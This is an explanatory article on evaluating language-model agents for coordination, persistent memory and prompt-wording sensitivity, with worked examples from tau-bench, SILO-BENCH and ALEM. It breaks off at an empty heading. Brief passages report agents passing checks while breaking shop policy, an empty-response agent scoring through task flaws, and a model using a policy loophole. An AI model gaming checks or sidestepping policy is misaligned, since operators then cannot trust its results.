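# Evaluating language model agents on multi-agent coordination and long-term memory

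## What an agent evaluation consists of

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a situation, takes an action such as calling a software tool, reads the result, and repeats until the task ends. Companies use agents to write software, search documents and deal with customers. An agent evaluation measures how well an agent does such work. Researchers give the agent a task whose correct outcome they already know, let it run, and score the result. A benchmark is a published set of such tasks with a common scoring rule.

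Most benchmarks give one agent a self-contained task, phrased in one way. In practice, several agents may share a job and have to coordinate, which means managing the dependencies between their actions. A customer may expect an agent to remember in June what it learned in March. Few people phrase instructions exactly as a benchmark does, so a score obtained with one phrasing may not hold for another. Tests of coordination, long-term memory and sensitivity to wording all build on the parts of an ordinary single-agent evaluation.

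### One task, part by part

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) simulates a shop and an airline whose customers an agent has to serve. In one of the shop tasks, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The shop's rules permit one return or one exchange per delivered order. A competent agent therefore explains the limit, quotes savings of $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange, and processes the return.

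The model under test produces either a message to the customer or a tool call. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that supplies the model with prompts and tools and carries out its actions. At the start of an episode (one run from a fresh start to a scored end), the harness puts the shop's policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before any conversation. It also provides descriptions of fifteen tools, seven of which can change records. The agent can read and alter the shop's database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders only through tool calls. A second language model, gpt-4-0613 in the original version, plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. This simulated user receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The episode ends when the simulated user produces a stop marker or the agent has taken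 thirty actions.

A program then computes the score, r = r_action × r_output. The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information; each is 0 otherwise. In the Davis task, however the conversation goes, the only change to the database must be the return of that bottle, with the refund going to a particular credit card, and the agent's messages must contain the strings 54.04 and 41.64.

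Such a check is fast and objective, but it needs a task with exactly one right ending. Yao and colleagues rewrote each instruction until trial runs showed no ambiguity, and ran every shop task at least forty times with gpt-4-turbo to find the ones it seldom or never solved. *τ³-Bench*, the 2026 version from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, corrects many of the errors that remained in the answer key. Yao and colleagues also point out that an agent can pass the check even if it breaks the shop's policy by returning the bottle without asking for confirmation.

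An agent evaluation scores the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) compared the four harnesses that come with τ-bench and found that the choice of harness shifted one model's reward by up to 0.267 and changed the ranking of models. They also audited their own data-extraction benchmark, in which the harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, leaving the model almost nothing to decide. Two frontier models scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. Scores on coordination and memory tests are similarly hard to attribute to the model when the harness assigns work to a team or selects the relevant memory before the model requests it.

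### When several agents take part

In the Davis task, only the agent can change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated customer tools as well. In one telecom task, a phone shows no service because it is in airplane mode and its SIM card has come loose, and only the customer can fix either fault. The agent has to ask what the phone displays, work out what is wrong and talk the customer through the repair one step at a time.

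A program assembles the telecom tasks in τ²-bench from small units. Each unit has one function that creates a fault, one that repairs it and one that tests for the repair. Combining the units produced 2,285 tasks, of which Barres and colleagues used 114. The program also verifies that the intended repair solves each task and that an incomplete repair does not. τ²-bench as a whole allows five kinds of check: database comparisons, tests on the final state, required information in the messages, required actions, and plain-language statements about the conversation, such as whether the agent diagnosed the cause. The telecom tasks use only tests on the final state.

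Barres and colleagues model the arrangement as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which two players act on one shared state, each observes only part of it, and a single reward depends on the outcome. To measure the effect of dividing control, they also tested one agent with all the tools, including the customer's. Average success was lower when the agent had to work with a simulated user, by 18 percentage points for gpt-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini (both April 2025 versions). Not all of that gap is due to coordination, because the lone agent also received a ticket that summarised the problem and stated what would count as success, and the simulated user made an error serious enough to prevent a solution in 6% of the telecom conversations that annotators reviewed.

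This evaluation tests only one of the two players. The other, the simulated user, follows requests and does not need to plan. A team evaluation gives two or more agents, each with its own context, the same task and scores what they achieve together. For example, one agent might handle Davis's return and another the exchange. Neither has seen what the other has read, and they can share what they find out only through messages, which take up turns and may arrive late or contain mistakes. They also share the same order, and because the shop permits only one return or one exchange, the agent that acts first prevents the other from acting on it. If the exchange goes through first, the task fails, even though that agent followed its own instructions. The evaluator has to decide who may write to whom, in what order the agents act and what each of them can see, and all of these choices can affect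 the score.

### When facts must last

A τ-bench episode starts with a fresh database and an empty conversation, so nothing carries over from earlier customers. A memory test needs at least two sessions. A session is one continuous stretch of interaction, after which the harness clears the model's context. For example, a customer might say in March that refunds should always go to a gift card, then return a lamp in June without repeating the preference. To get the June refund right, the agent must store the preference in March, keep it until June, retrieve it at the right moment and use it in the tool call. A failure at any of these steps leaves the same wrong refund in the database.

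The store in this example is persistent memory, meaning information that sits outside the context window and remains available in later sessions. The context window is the text a model can read at one time, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. A long window can hold dozens of old conversations, but something still has to save them and load them into the window. If the harness pastes every past transcript into the prompt, the test measures how well the model finds a fact in a long text, not whether the agent would have saved that fact.

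The banking tasks that Sierra added to the benchmark in March 2026 are a borderline case. They come with 698 policy documents, about 195,000 tokens (word fragments), which an agent can search or the harness can place in the context window. The agent reads these documents but never writes them, so neither arrangement tests persistent memory. The results do show that an agent can fail to use text in its window. GPT-5.2 had the best result at release, solving about 25% of the tasks, and success rose only to about 40% even when the prompt contained exactly the right documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses these tasks to study agents that learn from experience while the model itself stays fixed, because success depends on knowledge the model does not already have.

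### Where wording enters

Each of these parts brings text with it, and a different choice of words in any of them could change the score.

| Place | Who reads it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent | The shop's policy and general rules of conduct |
| Task text | The agent or the simulated user | Davis's wishes about the bottle, bed and chair |
| Tool descriptions | The agent | A note on the exchange tool that an order allows one return or exchange |
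| Role instructions | Each agent in a team | "You handle returns; your partner handles exchanges" |
| Memory template | The agent in a later session | The heading and layout under which stored facts appear |
| Simulated user's prompt | The simulated user | τ²-bench's rule to give details only when the agent asks |
| Judge's prompt | The judge, a language model that marks answers | The statement or scoring guide that the judge applies |

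In τ-bench, the agent receives the task only through a simulated user, a second model that reads the task text and puts it in its own words. Rewording the task therefore also changes that model's behaviour.

The same content can also appear in two places, as the rule about one return or exchange does in the shop's policy and in the description of the exchange tool. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the system prompt, gpt-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop, but from 33.2% to 10.8% at the airline. They attribute the small drop in the shop to its rules being close to common sense. The copies in the tool descriptions may also have helped, and an experiment that rewords only the policy would leave those copies unchanged.

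*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) translated different parts of τ²-bench into five languages used in Southeast Asia. Mean success was 0.62 in English, 0.61 with only the dialogue translated, 0.55 with only the tool descriptions translated, and 0.51 with the dialogue, tools, policies and database all translated. The tool-description condition covered two models and the others three, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Translation is also a much larger change than paraphrase. Still, the results are a reason to vary one part at a time.

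### Average success, pass@k and pass^k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The average success rate is the share of runs that pass, averaged over tasks. Another measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k independent runs of a task succeeds. It suits work such as programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep a good one. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, for work such as customer service, where every customer needs the first attempt to be right. When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k, averaged over tasks, both equal the average success rate.

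If an agent succeeds on a task with probability 0.8, three independent runs all succeed with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992.

A benchmark's pass^k is the mean of the pass^k values for its individual tasks. Raising the benchmark's average success rate to the power k gives a different, lower number when tasks differ in difficulty and k is greater than 1. For example, if an agent always solves one task and solves another with probability 0.6, its average success rate is 0.8 and its pass^3 is (1 + 0.216) / 2 = 0.608, whereas 0.8^3 is 0.512. If the agent always solves eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two, pass^k is 0.8 for every k.

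The difference is large in real data. In June 2024 gpt-4o passed about 61% of runs on the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. With equally hard tasks it would have been about 2%. So gpt-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. The average alone hides this, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out: an agent that fails on the same tasks every time can have the same average as one that fails at random. Users can plan around the fixed failures. (These scores are old. By March 2026, Sierra put text agents with reasoning at about 85% on its earlier customer-service tasks.)

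Evaluators have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs of a task succeed, Yao and colleagues use

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. Four successes in five runs yield an estimate of 4/10 = 0.4 for pass^3. Cubing the observed rate would yield 0.512, and that shortcut comes out too high on average.

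### Validity and reproducibility

A score is reproducible if someone else who repeats the evaluation would get the same result. A reproducible score may still not be valid, because a valid score must also reflect the ability that people take it to measure.

Some of τ-bench's airline tasks ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on gpt-4o. Because it does the same thing every time, it should score 38% again on a repeat of the test, and its pass^8 should also be 38%, which would make it look consistent. But it passes these tasks without being able to look up a booking or read a fare rule,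 which Zhu and colleagues call a failure of task validity. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. They distinguish it from outcome validity, which requires that a passing score means the agent succeeded at the task.

Invalid scores can also be too low. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after finding a policy loophole that served the customer better than the expected answer.

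Another problem is that a model may have seen a published benchmark's policies in training. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) rebrands the airline and the shop and replaces every policy value, so that an agent cannot score well by recalling the public versions. A memory test needs the same precaution, because an agent that already knows a fact from training can answer correctly even when its memory store is empty.

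## Checking which abilities existing benchmarks cover

A benchmark can require an ability without measuring it. For example, an agent working through a website has to keep track of the pages it has visited, but a benchmark that reports only task success doesn't show how well the agent did this. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) rates how well a benchmark covers an ability on a three-point scale. A benchmark gets 0 if it does not test the ability, 1 if its tasks exercise the ability without isolating it, and 2 if it scores or annotates the ability directly, which is the only rating that supports a conclusion about that ability.

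### Five questions to ask

An audit applies to one version of a benchmark. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool calls, began with simple one-step calls, and its second and third versions added conversations over several turns. An audit of version 1 would be wrong about version 3. With the version fixed, a researcher can ask:

1. Does the task need more than one agent? Take each participant in turn and ask whether it could finish the task with its own tools and information. If one of them could, the task permits a team but does not need one. Running that participant alone is a better check than reading the task description.
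2. Does each participant hold information or control that the others lack? Write down what each can read and what each can change. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, only the customer can switch off airplane mode, so the lists differ. Agents that all see the same files may still have to avoid overwriting each other's edits, but none of them has to ask another for a fact.
3. Does anything carry over between episodes? Imagine emptying the agent's store after every episode. If no score could change, the benchmark does not test persistent memory.
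4. Does the benchmark score several wordings of the same task? Different tasks from one template do not count. A benchmark that picks a wording at random for each run and reports one average also hides any difference between wordings.
5. Does it score repeated runs? The metric usually gives the answer. A pass^k score needs several runs of each task, whereas a plain success rate may come from one. Mazaheri and Mazaheri warn that public leaderboards often mix models with different harnesses, retry budgets and rules for keeping the best of several attempts.

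*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) offers a useful measure for the third question. Dependency distance is how far apart a piece of information and its later use are. They may be in the same turn, in different turns or in different sessions, and persistent memory matters only when they are in different sessions.

### Ten benchmarks

The answers below follow the descriptions in Huang and colleagues' survey, *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026), and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026). "Not recorded" means the answer can't be determined from these surveys. Benchmarks change, so anyone planning to use one should check its row against the current documentation.

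| Benchmark and task | Needs a second agent? | Divides information or control? | Carries anything between episodes? | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: repair code to resolve a GitHub issue | No | No | No | Share of issues resolved |
| WebArena: complete tasks on working copies of websites | No | No | No | Task success |
| OSWorld: operate a desktop computer | No | No | No | Task success |
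| GAIA: answer questions that require browsing and tools | No | No | No | Answer accuracy |
| AppWorld: act through the apps of fictitious users | No | No | No | Task success |
| BFCL, versions 1 to 3: call the right tools | No | No | No, only between turns | Correctness of calls |
| τ²-bench: serve a customer | A simulated user takes part | Yes, in telecom | No | pass^k |
| Gaia2: use email, messaging and calendar apps | In its collaboration tasks | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
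| MultiAgentBench: work as a team | Built for teams, need not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Task success, with some measures of teamwork |
| LifelongAgentBench: solve tasks in sequence | No | No | Yes, experience from earlier tasks | Task success |

Six of the ten benchmarks give a single agent everything it needs for a task, then reset before the next one. τ²-bench is the only one whose listed main score requires repeated success.

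The table has no column for wording because none of the three surveys systematically records whether benchmarks score models on several phrasings of a task. Yehudai and colleagues do mention that LLF-Bench, a test of learning from feedback, can randomise its task instructions to discourage overfitting. For most other benchmarks the question remains open, and results from Mazaheri and Mazaheri suggest that it matters. They asked eight models to diagnose errors in 400 short records of agents at work. Removing the list of nine possible diagnoses from the prompt lowered agreement with the reference label by between 15 and 40 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing a list of options changes the task more than a paraphrase does, and some of the drop may come from the unvalidated step that matched free-text answers to labels. Even so, the models' scores depended heavily on which of the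 two prompts was used.

### Why a team's score does not show coordination

Yehudai and colleagues treat planning, tool use, self-reflection and memory as the core abilities in agent evaluation. They do not include coordination, although they note that Gaia2 covers multi-agent collaboration. They searched Google Scholar and several paper archives, followed citations in both directions, and consulted specialists, including creators of leading benchmarks. They kept papers that contributed a benchmark, an evaluation framework or a significant method, and left out papers that only proposed a new agent. Their example search terms include "agent benchmark" and "tool use evaluation" but nothing about teams, so the search may partly explain why coordination is missing.

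That explanation does not work for *Beyond the Leaderboard*, because Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) did search for work on multi-agent coordination. Of the 27 benchmark, taxonomy and audit papers in their synthesis, two deal mainly with coordination, six with tool calls and six with failures in long tasks. The papers date from 2023 to 2026 and cover 19 benchmarks. Each had to provide a quantitative error analysis, a failure taxonomy grounded in hand-annotated runs, or an investigation of a benchmark's validity; a leaderboard score was not enough. Albayaydh and colleagues call the result a narrative synthesis, without a preregistered protocol. The count of two therefore suggests how much detailed failure analysis has focused on coordination, but it does not estimate how many coordination benchmarks exist.

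Zhang asks what the benchmarks that researchers use for teams actually report, and sorts the possible measures into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| Task success | Share of tasks completed |
| Parallelism efficiency | Time for a serial run ÷ time for the team; useful actions ÷ all actions by sub-agents |
| Collaboration quality | Duplicate messages ÷ all messages between agents |
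| Protocol overhead | Tokens for orchestration, messages and tool management ÷ all tokens; number of later events that one corrupted event spoils |

Task success doesn't measure a team's speed-up or protocol overhead. A team that finishes a job in 20 minutes, when the same job takes 30 minutes in series, has a speed-up of 1.5. If the team used 60,000 of its 100,000 tokens for messages and delegation, its protocol overhead is 0.6.

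Zhang calls a benchmark native to multi-agent systems if it reports at least three of the four dimensions. SWE-bench and WebArena report only task success. GAIA sometimes adds token cost, and OSWorld adds elapsed time. MultiAgentBench reports task success and, on some tasks, part of parallelism efficiency or collaboration quality. TAMAS, which tests teams against adversarial attacks, covers only the safety side of protocol overhead. As of May 4, 2026, Zhang had found no open benchmark that reports all four.

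This audit also relies on a small, selective sample. Zhang considered 116 records and kept 84, of which 18 are benchmarks, selected for their relevance to a discussion of training teams with reinforcement learning. The tags come from manual reading, with no measured agreement between annotators, and Zhang warns against treating the counts as figures for the whole field.

Zhang's four dimensions describe how a team worked, but a benchmark could report all four on tasks that one agent could finish alone. Measures that count messages also miss coordination that happens without text. For example, Zhang cites LatentMAS, a system whose agents exchange internal model states instead of written messages, with a reported gain of 14.6% and no extra training. An auditor therefore needs to ask the first two of the five questions as well as check Zhang's dimensions.

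Task success alone cannot show that agents coordinated, because extra computation can also raise it. Suppose one agent resolves a software issue with probability 0.4. If five copies try it independently, the probability that at least one produces a working repair is 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.922. A team of five that submitted a working repair whenever it had one would score far above the single agent, even though its members coordinated only on which repair to submit.

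That choice is difficult for agents. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten leading agents in which sampling more attempts did not reliably improve results, partly because the agents could not tell which attempt had worked. So a team does not automatically achieve the 0.922. If a team does beat a single agent, its lead may come from more attempts, better selection, a better prompt or an exchange of information, and we cannot tell which from the success rate alone.

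*Ask or Assume?*, a 2026 study cited by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, reports that a multi-agent harness raised the share of issues resolved from 61.2% to 69.4% on SWE-bench Verified tasks with underspecified descriptions. The harness asks for clarification when it detects an ambiguous request. The improvement could come from the answers, the division of work among agents, or the additional model calls. To attribute it to coordination, the researchers would need to compare the harness with a single agent that can ask the same questions on the same budget.

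### Why self-contained tasks say nothing about memory

An agent that solves 80% of a set of self-contained tasks without using notes from earlier tasks should solve 80% again if the harness erases its notes after each one. Because nothing needs to be remembered between tasks, an agent with excellent persistent memory would get the same score as an agent with none, and the score provides no evidence about memory.

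Memory can help on such tasks if the harness keeps it between tasks. An agent might learn how a site's search form works on one WebArena task and reuse the procedure on the next. Huang and colleagues report that agents that keep records of earlier web interactions substantially outperform agents without them on WebArena. Evidence about memory comes only from comparing the scores of the two conditions, with the same model and tasks. Because memory carries over, the order of the tasks can also affect the scores, so a researcher who runs this comparison has to report it.

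Huang and colleagues' survey is the main source on how widely benchmarks test memory. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "agent memory" and "personalization memory", searched major conference proceedings and journals by hand, and narrowed several hundred papers to 218, published between 2023 and 2025. Most of those papers propose memory systems. The survey covers benchmarks separately, in two groups.

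One group consists of 15 benchmarks built on conversations with a user, including LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Huang and colleagues mark whether each benchmark explicitly tests, touches on, or leaves out each of ten abilities. The benchmarks most consistently cover reasoning across several sessions and remembering a user's facts and preferences. Few explicitly test whether a system can compress a long history faithfully, and they often cover selective forgetting only partially or not at all. Only a few reward an agent for admitting that it was never told something. An assistant could do well on most of these tests and yet use a customer's old address after the customer had changed it, or invent an address the customer never gave.

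The other group contains about thirty task benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. The memory survey includes them because an agent on a long task has to keep track of downloaded files, completed fields and discovered constraints, which strains its context window. Huang and colleagues tag only two of them, Evo-Memory and LifelongAgentBench, as tests of whether an agent does better on later tasks by storing experience from earlier ones.

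The word "memory" covers both cases, which makes coverage look wider than it is. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's audit of 15 benchmarks, only ToolSandbox scores a 2 for memory and state, and ten others score a 1. But Yehudai and colleagues describe ToolSandbox as testing tool calls that depend on the state left by earlier calls. Those calls can all happen in one conversation, so ToolSandbox would fail the third question above. The audit's scores are also the judgment of two people, and the list of benchmarks in its text differs from the one in its scoring table by three entries.

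*Always-On Agents* (2026) reviews memory benchmarks against six demands: memory shared by several users, outdated facts, social relations and beliefs, actions with side effects, privacy and consent, and recovery from a bad memory. It excludes tests that give the model a long text or a set of retrieved documents.

A 2024 benchmark of long-term memory by Castillo-Bolado and colleagues, summarised by Yehudai and colleagues, provides some direct evidence that skill on separate tasks does not carry over to conversations that mix them. Models generally did well on single tasks but struggled when the same conversation switched back and forth between several. Models with short context windows and a long-term memory system could match or beat models with longer windows. These results are for 2024 models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

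Even a task that spans several sessions can fail to test memory. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey that characterises 82 records of memory benchmarks, points out that the correct output can also come from the current context or from knowledge learned in training. For example, if the agent has stored a customer's preference for refunds to the original card, and the shop does this by default, the agent will get it right even with an empty memory store. An auditor should run the agent without its memory store and remove the tasks it still solves, or at least report them separately.

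### When a narrow test is enough

Testing one agent on one closed task is useful because the run is short, the starting state is always the same, and fewer things can go wrong at once. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for benchmarks that isolate a single mechanism, because they make it easier to attribute a change in score to a particular component and they complement whole-system tests, which can mix several sources of error. Albayaydh and colleagues likewise find the most credible progress on short, well-specified tasks such as choosing a single tool, brief web navigation and coding with good tests.

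This defence holds if the claim is as narrow as the test. SWE-bench Verified is a sensible way to test whether a new model repairs code better than the old one. Narrow tests are also needed to interpret broader ones. If two agents working together fail to process a refund and an exchange, the researcher should first check whether each agent can do its half alone. Otherwise a failure to use the refund tool will look like a failure to coordinate.

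Adding up narrow results is an unreliable way to predict a broader one. Albayaydh and colleagues conclude that competence in the parts does not reliably add up to success on the whole. They cite TravelPlanner, a 2024 test of planning trips under many constraints, on which GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan in only 0.6% of cases, though it satisfied individual constraints far more often. Part of such a gap is arithmetic, since an agent that meets each of ten independent constraints with probability 0.9 meets all ten only 35% of the time. Predictions about coordination and memory are even less reliable, because no combination of single-agent, single-session scores includes the chance that one agent fails to tell another about a change, or that a preference recorded in March is missing in June.

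A narrow test can also include a second agent or an earlier session. ALEM, Silo-Bench and DPBench are narrow tests of coordination. For memory, *HEAMS* (2026) combines ten benchmarks and connects every memory system to the agent through the same interface. Differences in score therefore reflect the design of the memory rather than a change of agent, but some systems lose features and may behave differently with the harness they were designed for. The tests cover one user in a chat, and *HEAMS* acknowledges that offline tests cannot reveal every consequence of persistent memory in real use. Its scores can help a developer choose between two ways of storing a customer's preferences, but they cannot establish what happens when several customers share an account or when one agent's memory leaks to another.

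## Building a task that requires coordination

A task designer can make agents depend on one another in three ways. The designer can split information so that no agent has read everything the answer requires, interlock actions so that a step succeeds only if another agent acts at the same time or soon afterwards, or make several agents compete for a resource that only one can use at a time.

The τ-bench shop could supply all three. One agent might see Mei Davis's order while another sees the prices of cheaper replacements. A refund might go through only if a warehouse agent confirms the parcel within five minutes. Two agents would already compete over the same order, because the shop allows only one return or exchange per order.

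### Splitting information

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) tests teams on split information by dividing a data set equally among the agents. In the simplest task, a program draws random integers, gives each agent a share and records the largest number overall. Each agent sees only its own share, but every agent must submit the overall maximum. Because the program computes the answer as it makes the data, it can produce as many new instances as a researcher needs.

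The 30 tasks fall into three levels by how much the agents must communicate. At Level I, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others, as when finding a maximum. At Level II, each agent mainly needs data from its neighbours, as when computing a running total. At Level III, any agent may need data from any other, as when sorting. Liu and colleagues ran three open-weight models in teams of 2 to 100 agents, which communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files.

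They score each run of a team of N agents on four measures.

| Measure | Formula | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, S | Agents with the exact answer ÷ N | How many agents got it right; the team solves the task only if S = 1 |
| Partial correctness, P | (q₁ + … + q_N) ÷ N | Average quality of the answers, where each q lies between 0 and 1 |
| Token consumption, C | Output tokens of all agents ÷ rounds | Cost per round |
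| Communication density, D | Messages sent ÷ N(N − 1) | Average number of messages from each agent to each other agent |

At Level I, the quality score q is 1 if the agent's answer is within a set tolerance of the correct answer and 0 otherwise. At Level II, q is the share of elements the agent computed correctly. For sorting, q is the length of the longest correctly ordered subsequence divided by the length of the list.

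Suppose five agents have to sort ten numbers, and all five submit a list with one number in the wrong place. Nine of the ten numbers are in the right order, so each agent has q = 0.9 and the team has P = 0.9. No agent has the exact answer, so S = 0. If the agents sent 30 messages, D = 30 / (5 × 4) = 1.5.

No single value of D is ideal for every task. Twenty agents can find a maximum with 38 messages, a density of 0.1, if 19 of them report to one, which then replies to each. Sorting needs far more messages. A designer should therefore compare D with what the task requires and not treat more messages as better teamwork.

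On Level I tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a partial correctness of 88.0% and a success rate of 62.0%. Liu and colleagues attribute this 26-point gap to the stage where agents combine information rather than the stage where they exchange it. But the gap only shows that many wrong answers were close, and an agent that missed a message can get as close to the right total as one that received every number but added them incorrectly.

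Liu and colleagues' own review of about 300 runs points to several causes, which could occur in the same run. In 37.2% of the runs, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough teammates. In 29.9% they submitted conflicting answers, and in 28.6% they had all the data but computed the wrong result. Only the computing errors clearly fit their explanation. To find out where a team failed, a researcher needs a log of which data each agent had received when it answered. The size of the gap is also uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.1's partial correctness averages about 59% across the three levels but 47% across the three communication channels, although both averages should cover the same runs.

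Liu and colleagues also gave a single agent all the data. On Level III tasks sized for two agents, GPT-OSS-120B solved 80.0% alone, while pairs solved 41.0%. They express the loss as 1 − 41.0/80.0, or about 49%. With data for fifty agents, the single agent's rate fell to 26.7%, because the input was much longer, and the team's fell to zero. This comparison measures how much the success rate drops when the information is split among agents. A fair test of whether to use a team would also have to give both sides the same budget, which this comparison does not do.

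### Interlocking actions

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ALEM, a survival game in which many actions depend on one another. A forager, a miner and a warrior gather wood and ore, make tools, fight monsters and descend through nine levels. A game lasts up to 10,000 steps. At each step, each agent reads a description of its surroundings and chooses one action. It can also broadcast a short message and write private notes.

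Tessera and colleagues classify joint actions by the time gap between their parts. If one agent acts at step t and the other at step t′, the gap is Δt = |t − t′|.

- **Simultaneous actions (Δt = 0).** Two or three agents stand on different sides of the same tree or block of ore, face it, and act on the same step.
- **Handovers (small Δt).** One agent starts a job, such as mining a block, and another has to finish it within a few steps.
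- **Long-range dependence (large Δt).** One agent gathers wood for a pickaxe, and another uses the pickaxe to mine stone much later.

Language models found simultaneous actions harder than handovers, because simultaneous actions require agents to agree on a place and an exact step, while a handover allows some leeway. On simultaneous tasks where an agent acting alone earns no reward, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 18% of the available reward, and the next-best language models earned 9%.

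ALEM generates new joint tasks for each episode because agents could otherwise learn a fixed pattern instead of coordinating. A program selects which trees, ore, building sites and creatures require coordination, what kind they require, and how many agents must take part. Some simultaneous targets are "hard", so an agent acting alone gets nothing. Others are "soft", so a lone agent can take a small reward, and the team must decide whether the larger joint reward justifies walking to the target.

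A single number, α, sets how difficult coordination is. It leaves the map and the number of joint tasks unchanged.

| | Easy (α = 0.3) | Medium (α = 0.6) | Hard (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a non-specialist succeeds, 1 − α | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Attempts a non-specialist needs on average, 1/(1 − α) | 1.4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Time window for a handover, in steps | 9–17 | 5–10 | 3–6 |
| Chance that a lone attempt on a soft target fails | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

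Making a pickaxe is the miner's job, and the miner always succeeds. On Hard, a warrior who tries it needs ten attempts on average, and there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the first ten all fail. Asking the miner is usually better, but a team whose miner has died can still continue. A higher α also makes it more likely that a joint task needs all three agents.

#### Results on Hard

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models, none of them trained on the game, in teams of three copies of the same model. They ran 20 seeded games per difficulty with each open-weight model and 10 with each closed one. The coordination score is the share of the available reward for joint achievements that a team earns, and the base score is the share it earns of all other available reward. For comparison, they trained other agents on the game by reinforcement learning and wrote a scripted policy that could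 see the whole map.

| Team, on Hard | Coordination | Base tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5% | 13.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2% | 11.8% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.8% | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 9.5% | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| Mean of the 13 models | 6.9% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Trained agents, after 1 billion steps | 17.6% | 13.6% | 15.3% |
| Scripted policy | 17.0% | 7.3% | 11.4% |
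| Three people, one game | 18.9% | 24.4% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.4's results are the best reason to score coordination separately. It ranked second among the 13 models in total score because of its performance on base tasks. On coordination, it scored lower than the much smaller Gemma 4 26B, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without any practice, matched agents trained for a billion steps.

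The average language model's total score was almost the same on Easy (6.1%) and Hard (6.2%). Most models coordinated so rarely that a higher α could hardly lower their scores. The trained agents' coordination score, however, fell from 22.0% to 17.6%. Studying the effect of difficulty therefore requires agents that can already do the easy version.

The human result comes from a small pilot in which three of the researchers played one game on Hard and stopped after 455 steps with everyone alive. They knew the game well because they had helped build it, and a single game gives no measure of variation. Their lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was mostly in base tasks. Their coordination score of 18.9% is within Gemini's confidence interval of 13.5% to 21.5%, though it could have risen if they had kept playing.

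The scores also depend on how much information the harness gives the agents. By default, an agent reads, for example, that the building site to its north requires two agents to build at the same moment. When Gemma 4 31B received the full rules of the underlying game but no coordination rules or hints, its coordination score was 0.7% instead of 8.8%. So by default, ALEM mainly tests whether agents can carry out a joint action once they are told it is needed, not whether they can notice the need themselves.

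#### Removing messages, notes and reasoning

To see what the agents relied on, Tessera and colleagues removed one component at a time for two models on Hard. They could not switch off Gemini's reasoning completely, so they set it to the lowest level.

| Component removed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, coordination | Gemini 3.1 Pro, base | Gemma 4 31B, coordination | Gemma 4 31B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 13.8% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
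| Messages | 5.3% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| Private notes | 13.1% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning | 9.7% | 10.3% | 5.5% | 4.6% |

Without messages, both models lost more than half of their coordination score and little or nothing on base tasks. This is good evidence that the coordination score measures something other than general skill at the game. Less reasoning, by contrast, lowered both the coordination and base-task scores.

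Losing the notes lowered Gemini's coordination score but hardly changed Gemma's. The two models used their notes differently. A language model labelled samples of the notes and found an ordered plan in 68.7% of Gemini's entries and 32.5% of Gemma's, though Tessera and colleagues did not check those labels against human ones. The agents could still read their last eight observations and actions, and the notes disappear when the game ends, so this experiment does not test persistent memory or stores that several agents share.

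#### Teams of different models

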